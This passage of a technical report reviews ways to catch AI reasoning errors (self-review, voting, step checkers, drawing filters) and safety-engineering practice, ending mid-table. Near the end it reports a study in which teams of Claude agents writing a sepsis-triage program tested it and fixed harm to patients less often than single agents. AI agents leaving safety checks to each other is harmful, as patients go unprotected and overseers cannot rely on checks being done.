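These arguments are compatible because they mostly concern different errors. Readable reasoning helps reviewers find decisions the model wrote down, such as Gemini's choice to believe the caption about the bananas, but it does little to reveal a misreading of the photograph that the model never questioned. A reviewer who has the photograph can still check the reading the model stated, which would be impossible if that step existed only as a vector.

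## Trials of checking, voting and looking again

A check is useful only if it can avoid repeating the mistake it is meant to catch. A model that rereads its own answer has the same training, the same interpretation of the image and usually the same text in its context as when it made the mistake. Fresh attempts by the same model have less in common with the original, a different model has even less, and a known correct answer is independent of the model. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on small open models.

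### A model reviews its own answer

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its answer and correct any mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this without giving the models any outside feedback. The models of that time struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after the review.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Three older text models each attempted 500 school mathematics problems, and each then reviewed only its own wrong answers.

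| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected in one review | Corrected after guessing the faulty step | Corrected in up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Detecting an error and correcting it were largely separate abilities. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong but corrected 43, presumably by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. A system that asked for a correction only when the model reported an error would have missed most of these corrections.

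Two of the three models did worse when given a hint about which step was faulty. Each model had chosen the step itself, so a wrong guess could misdirect it. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct, citing the fact that DeepSeek was the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek's correction rate is based on only 30 errors, and its 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of the other two models. The models also labelled their own error types, so the support for this explanation is weak.

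The study doesn't report how often review turned right answers into wrong ones. This matters more for accurate models, which have more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. DeepSeek had 470 right answers and repaired five wrong ones, so its accuracy would have fallen if review had spoiled more than about 1% of the right answers. GPT-3.5 had 332 right answers and repaired 45 wrong ones, so it could have spoiled 13% of its right answers and still gained accuracy.

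It is also unclear whether reflection produced the large gains over three rounds. Solving each problem three more times from scratch might have done as well, but the study did not include that comparison.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain signs of an error that its output does not mention. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a step checker on this activity. They collected correct reasoning steps and had GPT-4o write a wrong alternative for each. They looked for the attention heads, small components of the network, whose activity best separated right steps from wrong ones. Some single heads did so with up to 85% accuracy.

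A small classifier combines the most informative heads into one confidence score. The model proposes several versions of each reasoning step, and the system continues from those with the highest scores. Chen and colleagues report that this method is more accurate than plain voting, both with and without images.

Even an imperfect checker could help a good deal over a long chain. Suppose that 10% of steps are wrong and the checker judges right and wrong steps with 85% accuracy. The share of wrong steps among those it accepts is then

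$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.15}{0.10 \times 0.15 + 0.90 \times 0.85} \approx 1.9\%$$

and ten accepted steps are all right 82% of the time, compared with 35% for ten unchecked ones. This assumes that the checker is as good on the model's own errors as on GPT-4o's. For the arithmetic data, GPT-4o wrote errors of calculation, logic and common sense, which resemble a misread label only loosely. If the image encoder lost the decimal point, the model's later activity may contain no trace of it.

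### Scoring, filtering and voting on crops

*Reliable Thinking with Images* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model's own uncertainty, but combines it with repeated attempts. Its method, RTWI, is for models that enlarge parts of a picture before answering, and it targets both badly placed crops and misread ones.

The method has no direct way of judging a crop, so it scores the text in which the model requests one. The spread of the model's next-token probabilities, called entropy, is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible:

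$$h = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The procedure then has four steps:

1. The model makes up to 32 separate attempts at the question.
2. For each attempt, the system averages the highest entropies in the cropping stage and puts a minus sign in front, which gives a reliability score $w_m$. It does the same for the answering stage, which gives $w_r$. Scores closer to zero mean less doubt.
3. The system sets a threshold for each stage at the lowest 40% of scores, and discards an attempt that falls below either one.
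4. The remaining attempts vote, each with the weight

$$C = \exp\!\left(\frac{\max(w_r - w_m,\ 0)}{|w_m + w_r|\;\tau}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.1 for the thinking version of the model. The formula rewards attempts in which the model became more confident after seeing the crop, because Li, Yang and colleagues found that confidence tends to jump this way when the answer is right. Three invented attempts illustrate how strong the effect is.

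| Attempt | $w_m$ | $w_r$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure where to look, then much surer | −1.0 | −0.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsure throughout | −1.0 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| Fairly sure throughout | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Oddly, the attempt in which the model was fairly sure throughout counts least. If a model finds the right spot at once, its confidence cannot rise much.

The trial has a good control because every method used the same 32 attempts. The table gives accuracy for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL 8B. The figures for VSTAR and HR-Bench are averages of two subsets.

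| Benchmark | One attempt | Plain majority vote | RTWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSTAR (small objects) | 76.0% | 78.8% | 83.4% |
| HR-Bench 4K (large pictures) | 70.2% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 18.7% | 19.9% | 23.2% |
| LogicVista (logic) | 44.3% | 46.4% | 61.7% |

On VSTAR, voting alone accounts for 2.8 of the 7.4 points gained. Scoring and filtering account for the other 4.6, or about nine of the 191 questions. The gain on LogicVista is much larger. The non-thinking version of the model started higher and gained less. Its VSTAR score rose from 90.9% with a plain vote to 92.8%.

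The method cuts an attempt short if it looks unreliable, and stops making new attempts once the answers agree. On VSTAR this saved 61% of the tokens, but each question still used as many tokens as about 12 full attempts.

The retained crops matched the correct regions only slightly better than those from plain voting. On the perception questions of TreeBench, a benchmark that marks these regions, the overlap was 35.1%, compared with 32.5% for plain voting. The main weakness is that entropy measures how unsure the model is, not whether it is wrong. If the nurse's assistant wrongly but confidently reads "25 mg/mL" every time, all 32 attempts look reliable.

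### Stopping a drawing before it is finished

Generated helper images, which can add false details, need a different check. In *Model Guides You How to Draw*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tried to count how often such images help. They used a unified model trained on MathCanvas, a set of mathematics solutions with drawings. Each time the model started a drawing, they continued the same reasoning once with the image and once without it.

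The image turned a wrong answer into a right one in 27.1% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 25.5%. The only other category was cases where both answers were right, so the percentages probably exclude questions the model got wrong either way.

Chance could produce much the same near-balance, so it is not strong evidence of harm. If two runs are each right half the time, independently, then on 25% of questions only the first is right and on another 25% only the second is, even if the image has no effect. Gao and colleagues also found that 40.5% of problems had both helpful and harmful drawings across 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that harm depends on the course of the reasoning, but random variation would cause it too. Comparing two runs without the image would have shown how much of the count was noise.

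Their remedy, AdaViG, gives better evidence. The model draws by removing noise from an image in 50 steps, and the method inspects its attention weights after the fifth. It calculates two quantities:

- *Generation intent* is the attention that the emerging image pays to the written reasoning, as a share of its attention to that text and the original picture together.
- *Visual fidelity* is the attention that it pays to the original picture.

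If the intent and fidelity scores are both below fixed thresholds, the system abandons the drawing and the model continues in text. In one geometry problem, intent was 0.22 (threshold 0.6) and fidelity was 0.006 (threshold 0.01), so the system stopped the drawing. The model then answered correctly, though it had answered wrongly with the finished drawing.

The method raised the MathCanvas model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 50.5%. Two controls tested whether it mattered which drawings were chosen or only how many there were.

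| Setting | MathVista (geometry) | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Every drawing finished | 77.9% | 42.3% |
| No drawings | 76.9% | 42.8% |
| As many drawings dropped as with AdaViG, at random | 77.2% | 42.8% |
| AdaViG | 81.3% | 48.0% |

Removing selected drawings helped, while removing drawings at random made little difference. So some drawings do harm, and the model's attention can predict which ones. The first count alone was not enough to establish this. Gao and colleagues had set the thresholds on a separate benchmark rather than fitting them to these questions.

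The DynaMath result, however, is hard to explain. The model makes only about 0.3 drawings per question there, and AdaViG drops 83% of them, leaving about five drawings per 100 questions. Accuracy is still 5.2 points higher than with no drawings. To produce that gain, nearly every remaining drawing would have to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The MathVista result is easier to explain, because the model draws more often there and AdaViG keeps 71% of the drawings.

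Unlike repeated attempts, this check saves time. It shortened the MathCanvas model's answers by 15% to 31% and those of a second unified model, which draws more often, by 25% to 46%.

### Voting until one answer leads

Voting among fresh attempts is a more independent check than having a model judge one attempt, because a random slip in one context need not occur in the others. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested this on MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short code. One copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b kept track of the whole calculation, which took 196 dependent steps. It passed each operation to another copy, which computed it three times, each in a fresh context, and returned the majority result. A tie triggered further attempts.

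The system completed the calculation without an exact calculator. Its typical error was to find the right sum and then subtract the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$. If each attempt had a 1% chance of this error, 196 single attempts would all be right 14% of the time. Taking the majority of three attempts for each of the 196 results would raise that to 94%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes the idea much further with MAKER, a system that solved a million-step puzzle without an error. Each vote covers one very small step. The system collects votes until one answer leads every other by a margin of $k$, then moves on to the next step.

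The mathematics shows why a small margin is enough. Let $p$ be the chance that a vote is right, and take the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by $k$. The original sequence has exactly $k$ more right votes, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely. This holds for every such pair, so

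$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and the chance that all $s$ steps are right is this number to the power of $s$. The table gives the margin needed for at least a 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

| Error rate per vote | Margin $k$ | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |

The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a 10% error rate, a thousand-step task needs a margin of 5 and a million-step task needs 8. Longer tasks therefore need only slightly more computation per step.

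The steps have to be small because errors within a vote add up. If each vote covered ten steps with a 10% error rate per step, only 35% of votes would be entirely right. The right answer might still win if the wrong ones differed enough from each other, but the formula would no longer guarantee it.

### When every voter sees the same blur

Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but a model may repeat the same misreading every time. Suppose 10% of all label readings are wrong. If every label has the same 10% chance of being misread on each attempt, voting until one answer leads by 8 votes reduces the error rate to about 1 in 43 million. If instead one label in ten is so blurred that the model always misreads it, the error rate stays at 10% no matter how many votes are taken.

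Voting can even make an error more likely. If 70% of readings of the nurse's label wrongly give 25, a vote with a margin of 4 is wrong 97% of the time. The large majority would also look like strong confirmation of the wrong answer.

The RTWI trial suggests that shared errors are common in visual tasks. With 76% accuracy per attempt and independent errors, a majority of 32 attempts would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but the actual vote on VSTAR was right 78.8% of the time. Voting lowered accuracy on TreeBench's reasoning questions from 32.8% to 30.9%. Most of the errors evidently recur across attempts, even though each attempt can choose its own crops. Not all of them are misreadings.

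The million-step result therefore probably applies to the calculations that follow a reading, but much less to the reading itself. None of these trials tested it, but voters might do better if each had different evidence, such as a separate photograph of the vial or a different crop from the full-size file, because they would be less likely to fail from a common cause.

### A different model checks each step

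A second model can examine the same evidence with different training. In *What, Whether and How?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested such models as *process reward models*, which score each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. Five annotators labelled steps in attempts by four models that crop and zoom. The resulting benchmark has 1,206 attempts and 12,714 steps, of which 41% are wrong.

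The table gives the percentage of each error type that three checkers and people detected. Ovis2-34B was among the best of the open models.

| Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ovis2-34B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an object | 64.0 | 61.5 | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Misreads a colour, shape or other attribute | 52.9 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 85.4 |
| Misreads a position or other relation | 40.1 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 85.1 |
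| Uses an image tool wrongly | 4.6 | 38.2 | 57.5 | 82.3 |
| Misunderstands the question | 58.2 | 49.3 | 47.0 | 83.2 |
| Gives an answer that does not follow from the reasoning | 79.3 | 51.7 | 68.3 | 85.8 |
| Continues after the answer is settled | 33.3 | 70.8 | 45.6 | 87.2 |

GPT-4o did best at catching answers that contradicted the reasoning, which a reader can find from the text alone. It missed nearly all the faulty uses of image tools. All three checkers missed more than half of the errors about positions and relations. Most models also judged text steps better than steps that extract part of an image.

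The checkers accepted too many wrong steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 78.9% of right steps but rejected only 38.8% of wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 61%. If these rates applied to every step labelled right or wrong, 38% of the accepted steps would still be wrong, compared with 44% before the check. For long chains, the theorem on checked reuse requires a far lower error rate among accepted steps.

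Gemini's reported overall accuracy, 36.8%, is lower than its accuracy on right steps and on wrong steps, so the study must have counted these differently. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model catches errors. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest of the 12 models, 52.4%, but it caught fewer than 4% of the errors of any type, and a checker that approved every step would score about 53%.

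Even weak checkers improved the answers somewhat. Zhou and colleagues had each of four models propose eight versions of each step, for up to ten steps, and had a checker choose the best. Three of the models gained between 1% and 8%, while Pixel-Reasoner gained little or nothing. The baseline was the same model without the checker or the eight versions, so a plain vote among eight complete answers might have produced part of the gain.

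These checkers were general models instructed to score steps, with no special training for it. Trained checkers and the much stronger models of late 2026 would presumably do better.

### Verifying drawings before learning from them

During training, a developer often knows the correct answer, which is the most independent check available. Chen and Huang (2026), in *SelfThinker*, use it to select the drawings a model learns from. Their starting point is ThinkMorph, a 7-billion-parameter unified model that draws helper images. For each training problem it makes six attempts, each with its own drawing, and an unchanged copy of the model scores every drawing $v$:

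$$u(v) = \log \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{picture, question}, v) - \log \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{picture, question})$$

The score is positive if the drawing makes the correct answer more likely. In a search task, drawings with a box around the right object scored an average of 0.31 higher than drawings made for other problems, while drawings with a box around a wrong object scored an average of 0.04 lower.

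The system keeps the best of the six drawings if it beats the second-highest score among six drawings from other problems. This threshold is easy to pass. If the model's own drawings were no better than the unrelated ones, the best would fail only when the two highest of all twelve scores belonged to unrelated drawings. The chance of that is $\frac{6}{12} \times \frac{5}{11}$, or 23%, so 77% of problems would pass. In the training sets, 73% of the search problems and 80% of the maze problems passed. These rates are so close to 77% that the threshold seems to hardly test the drawings' quality, although choosing the best of six may still favour good ones.

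The model then learns to answer without the drawing. A teacher copy of the model receives the problem and the selected drawing, while a student copy receives only the problem and writes an answer. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. In use, the student produces only text.

The average over seven benchmarks rose from 52.7% to 64.0%. The controls show that most of this gain did not come from the drawings.

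| What the teacher saw in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (No training) | 52.7% |
| An instruction to reason, without a second image | 60.7% |
| Random noise as the second image | 61.8% |
| The selected drawing | 64.0% |

The selected drawing added 2.2 points over noise. This may overstate the gain, because 64.0% was the best of 13 training runs. The runs averaged 62.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0, which is only 0.6 points above the noise result. Chen and Huang did not test a teacher that saw unselected drawings, so the trial does not isolate the effect of verification.

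Part of the gain came from fixing a fault. When ThinkMorph cannot draw, it often stops at the point where it would have started an image. On five of the benchmarks, it answered only 32% to 73% of questions before training and 77% to 100% after. Training also helped on questions that ThinkMorph had already answered.

### Training a model to answer without drawing

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-OPSD*, trained the same base model in nearly the same way, but used helper images from a training set instead of the model's own selected drawings. They first tested whether ThinkMorph needs its drawings. It averaged 70.6% on nine benchmarks with drawings and 69.9% without them, and replacing the drawings with noise made little difference.

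After training, the student averaged 74.0% without drawing anything. It took 10.0 seconds per question, compared with 142.8 seconds for ThinkMorph with drawings. The largest gains were on spatial puzzles. Accuracy on VSTAR fell from 67.0% to 64.9%, so explicit images may still help with small details.

The paper reports a gain of 10.3 points over ordinary training on written solutions, but only 0.4 points when the teacher was given noise instead of real images. Ordinary training started from a weaker model, so ThinkMorph with drawing switched off is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, training with real images raised the score by 4.1 points, and training with noise lowered it by 5.8.

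In SelfThinker, training with noise raised the same base model's score by 9.1 points. On maze problems from the same benchmark, ThinkMorph without drawings scored 73.3% in one study and 1.2% in the other, so the two groups evidently tested the model under different conditions. The gap most likely comes from how each test handled a model that stops at the point where it would draw. The averages from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and whether the content of the drawings matters remains open.

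Both students avoid one source of error propagation because they never produce a false picture for later steps to rely on. They can still misread the original picture.

### The trials on one scale

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when starting accuracy differs, since a model at 90% can gain fewer points than one at 50%. The share of errors that a remedy removes is a fairer measure, although the benchmarks still differ in difficulty.

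| Remedy and test | Errors removed, compared with no remedy | Errors removed, compared with a control | Control | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, VSTAR | 12% | – | None | 32 attempts |
| RTWI, VSTAR | 31% | 22% | Plain vote on the same attempts | About 12 attempts |
| AdaViG, MathVista | 15% | 18% | Same number of drawings dropped at random | 15% less time |
| SelfThinker, seven benchmarks | 24% | 6% | Teacher saw noise | No drawing |
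| Visual-OPSD, nine benchmarks | 12% | 14% | Drawing switched off, no training | 93% less time than with drawing |

SelfThinker has one of the largest gains in the first column and the smallest gain in the second, which falls to about 2% if the average of its 13 runs is used. RTWI keeps most of its advantage against a fair control but needs many times the computation of a single answer. AdaViG is the only remedy here that improved accuracy and saved time without training, but it applies only to models that draw.

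The table omits the step-checker search and the three rounds of self-review because neither trial controlled for the extra computation. A fair test would compare each method with a plain vote over fresh attempts that used the same number of tokens. For self-review, it would also have to include the answers that were right before the review.

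## Safety engineering practices for containing errors

The best remedy in those trials left more than two thirds of the errors in place. Engineers who design aircraft, cars and chemical plants assume that some faults will always get through, so they try to keep any one fault from causing an accident. Most of their practices can apply to the medicine-label assistant, which misread 2.5 mg/mL as 25 mg/mL and proposed 2 mL when the patient needed 20 mL.

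### Looking for hazards in advance

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, engineers list how each part of a system can fail, what the failure would cause and how anyone would notice it. Many teams also score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The scores below are invented examples for the label system.

| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
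|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | The decimal point disappears | A tenth of the dose | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Saved note | It records 50 mg when the patient received 5 mg | A twentyfold rise the next day | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
| Photograph | The label is blurred | The model guesses a figure | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| Calculation | The model multiplies instead of dividing | A proposed volume of 125 mL | 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 |

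The lost decimal point ranks first because nobody who reads only the text could notice it, and the wrong calculation ranks last because a nurse would question 125 mL at once. The saved note is the most dangerous failure but ranks only second, so engineers should not rely on the product alone.

The method considers one broken part at a time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find accidents in which nothing has broken. Analysts map which part of the system controls which, and what feedback it receives. For every instruction that passes between them, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to mistime it, or to let it run too long. The label assistant could do all four:

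- It gives a volume based on an unchecked reading.
- It gives no warning when the label is hard to read.
- It warns the nurse after the injection.
- It keeps using a stored concentration after the hospital changes supplier.

Suppose the assistant misreads a dose in a photograph as 2 mL and records it in its notes. The application deletes photographs after an hour to save space, nurses may query a dose at the end of a shift, and the assistant answers these queries from its notes. Each rule is reasonable and each part follows its rule, but a nurse who queries the dose will have the misreading confirmed. A table of component failures could easily miss this. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would lead to a new system-wide rule that the assistant must never confirm a dose from a note alone.

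### A test car that kept discarding its evidence

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system reported no sensor or other failure during the trip, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

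The software combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object, then predicted the object's path from its type and its earlier positions. If the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its classification of her kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
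|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
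| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The sensors detected the pedestrian throughout, and her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing. But the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it continually classified as a pedestrian, and it never did so for her.

Other design decisions removed the remaining protection. When the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms, and did not alert the operator. After that second, it was designed to brake fully only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

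Based on the report's figures, a correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would probably have given the car enough room to stop. It was then 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Within the software's braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, or 62 metres with the one-second delay. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving.

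In this system, which was not a language model, an uncertain classification determined which evidence the next stage could use. A multimodal system loses information in a similar way when it stores a caption and deletes the picture.

### Barriers between a misreading and a patient

In engineering, a *barrier* is anything that stops a fault from causing harm. For the label assistant, the most basic barrier is to keep the full-size photograph and link every reading to it.

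The system should also record where each intermediate output came from and what anyone has checked it against.

| Intermediate output | Derived from | Check so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg/mL | Resized photograph | None | Unverified |
| 2 mL | 25 mg/mL and the ordered dose | Multiplied back | Unverified |
| "The patient received 50 mg" | 2 mL | None | Unverified |

The volume remains unverified even though the arithmetic passed its check, because an output can be no better verified than the least verified thing it depends on. This rule prevents the false acceptance in the original example. If somebody corrects the concentration, a program can also follow the links in the other direction to find the note and mark it as wrong.

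Checking everything takes too much time, so the most thorough check belongs just before an action that nobody can undo. If the assistant reads 200 labels a day and 20 of the readings lead to injections, those 20 need a second reading from an independent source. An entry in the patient's record deserves nearly as much care, because other people and systems may act on it.

*Saved states* let a system return to an earlier point. They help only if the system keeps them longer than an error can go unnoticed, because any state saved after the error contains it. The system also needs new evidence, such as a closer photograph, before it tries again. Restoring a saved state cannot undo physical actions already taken, such as giving a patient an injection.

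A *plausibility limit* rejects values outside a set range, and its usefulness depends on which quantity it applies to. Suppose the hospital stocks this medicine only at 2.5 and 5 mg/mL. A limit on concentration then rejects 25 mg/mL immediately. A 30 mL limit on volume accepts the wrong 2 mL. An 80 mg limit on dose also accepts the first error, because the system's figure for the dose is 50 mg, but it blocks the 100 mg that the system proposes the next day.

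The simplest response to a failed check is to stop, if stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that each ran two separately written programs and compared the results. In the flap controls of the Airbus A310, a persistent disagreement disconnected the system, and the crew could continue safely with backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A label assistant can usually refuse to give a volume, but in an emergency the delay may harm the patient, so the hospital needs a quick alternative.

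Systems often hand over to a person instead, and the Tempe crash shows how badly this can go. The operator had to supervise a system that rarely required her to intervene, then act within a second or so. A nurse who approves the assistant's readings all day may become inattentive in the same way. It would be better for the nurse to read the vial and type in the concentration before the assistant displays its own figure. The system could then compare two readings, whereas an approval button would often give it only one.

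### Why two checks can be worth little more than one

Several barriers protect the patient only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of errors.

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as an unreadable photograph. The shared misses amount to 2% of all errors, and each check separately misses a further 8%. A common engineering approximation, the *beta-factor model*, adds the two contributions:

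$$0.02 + 0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0264$$

Together, the two checks miss 2.64% of errors, more than two and a half times the rate expected if they failed independently. Adding more checks with the same cause of failure barely lowers that rate.

| Number of checks | Errors missed by all, if independent | Errors missed by all, if a fifth of the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
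| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

With two checks, reducing the shared part from a fifth to a twentieth lowers the figure to 1.4%, which is lower than any number of checks could reach if the shared part stayed at a fifth.

Engineers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote independently from one specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All 27 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases and then ran on a million more. Of these programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases.

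More than one program failed in 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Four programmers had wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which can fail when the computer rounds the numbers. The specification was not at fault. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder.

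The experiment's published counts also support using diversity, although the experiment is often taken as a refutation of it. An average program failed in 702 of the million cases, while an average pair failed together in 13. Comparing two programs would therefore have exposed all but about 2% of one program's failures. If the programs had failed independently, that figure would have been about 0.05%. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

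People are trying the method again now that AI has made it cheap to write several versions of a program, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. If one AI model writes all the versions, they will probably share more faults than the students' programs did.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured shared errors in 17 openly available models that answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families, each with its own architecture and training methods. On the main benchmark, the correlation between two models' scores across questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. By a statistical measure of how much the models differ, the 17 models together were equivalent to about three independent voters.

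These correlations can be applied to the two checks. If each misses a share $p$ of errors and the correlation between their misses is $r$, both miss

$$p^2 + r\,p\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.53$, the result is 5.8%. Two models from one family, with $r = 0.67$, would miss 7.0%. The earlier example, in which a fifth of the misses were shared, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18.

This is a rough guide, because Bugaud measured how models answer questions rather than how they check each other. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key would also raise the correlation by marking several correct models wrong on the same question. But much of the correlation probably comes from pictures that are hard for every model, and a second check would fail on those pictures too.

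On the same benchmark, a vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.70%, compared with 86.29% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each model family a single vote corrected about a quarter of those errors but introduced roughly as many new ones, because weak families counted as much as strong ones. A version that gave stronger families more weight reached 87.19%.

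Models can also agree on a wrong answer, which makes the error harder to notice. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes questions on which three separately trained models gave the same confident wrong answer and ignored the relevant part of the picture. For instance, they denied that an object was there or misread its colour. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a text benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which.

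Checking a model's output with a different company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Pairing the two strongest models may therefore be a poor way to get an independent check. Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, lists "monoculture collapse" among the ways that systems of AI agents can fail.

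A second model chosen as a checker should be judged by how often it exposes the first model's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. Suppose that two models each misread 10% of labels, including 5% that both misread. At least one model is then wrong on 15% of labels. If they give the same wrong figure for four fifths of the labels they both misread, comparing their answers would miss 4 of every 15 labels with an error.

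For a misread label, the source of the evidence probably matters more than the choice of model.

| Second check | What it shares with the first reading |
|---|---|
| The same model reads the same file again | Model and photograph |
| Another company's model reads the same file | Photograph, and perhaps habits from similar training |
| The same model reads a full-size crop | Model and original photograph, but not the resizing |
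| A scanner looks up the vial's barcode | Neither |
| The nurse reads the vial before seeing the result | Neither |

The barcode has its own weaknesses, since a wrong entry in the hospital's database would affect every vial of the product and would cause errors in any other check that used the database.

### Agents that leave the safety check to each other

A check can also fail because nobody carries it out. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others. All agents in a run used the same Claude model, and each combination of model and set-up ran about 30 times.

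The program could not meet both its safety and cost goals. Its safety score, the share of sepsis cases it caught, had to be at least 95%, and the average cost could not exceed $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so meeting the safety goal required at least $1,445 per patient on average.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for two others, and only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a different task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer evidently cannot predict how a team will behave by testing only a single agent.

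Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. An AI model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of nine had more agents who could have done this, yet they tested the program and discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. The table gives each set-up's gain in safety score over the ordinary team, before and after adjusting for these three behaviours.

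| Set-up | Gain, in points | Gain after adjustment | Share explained by the behaviours |
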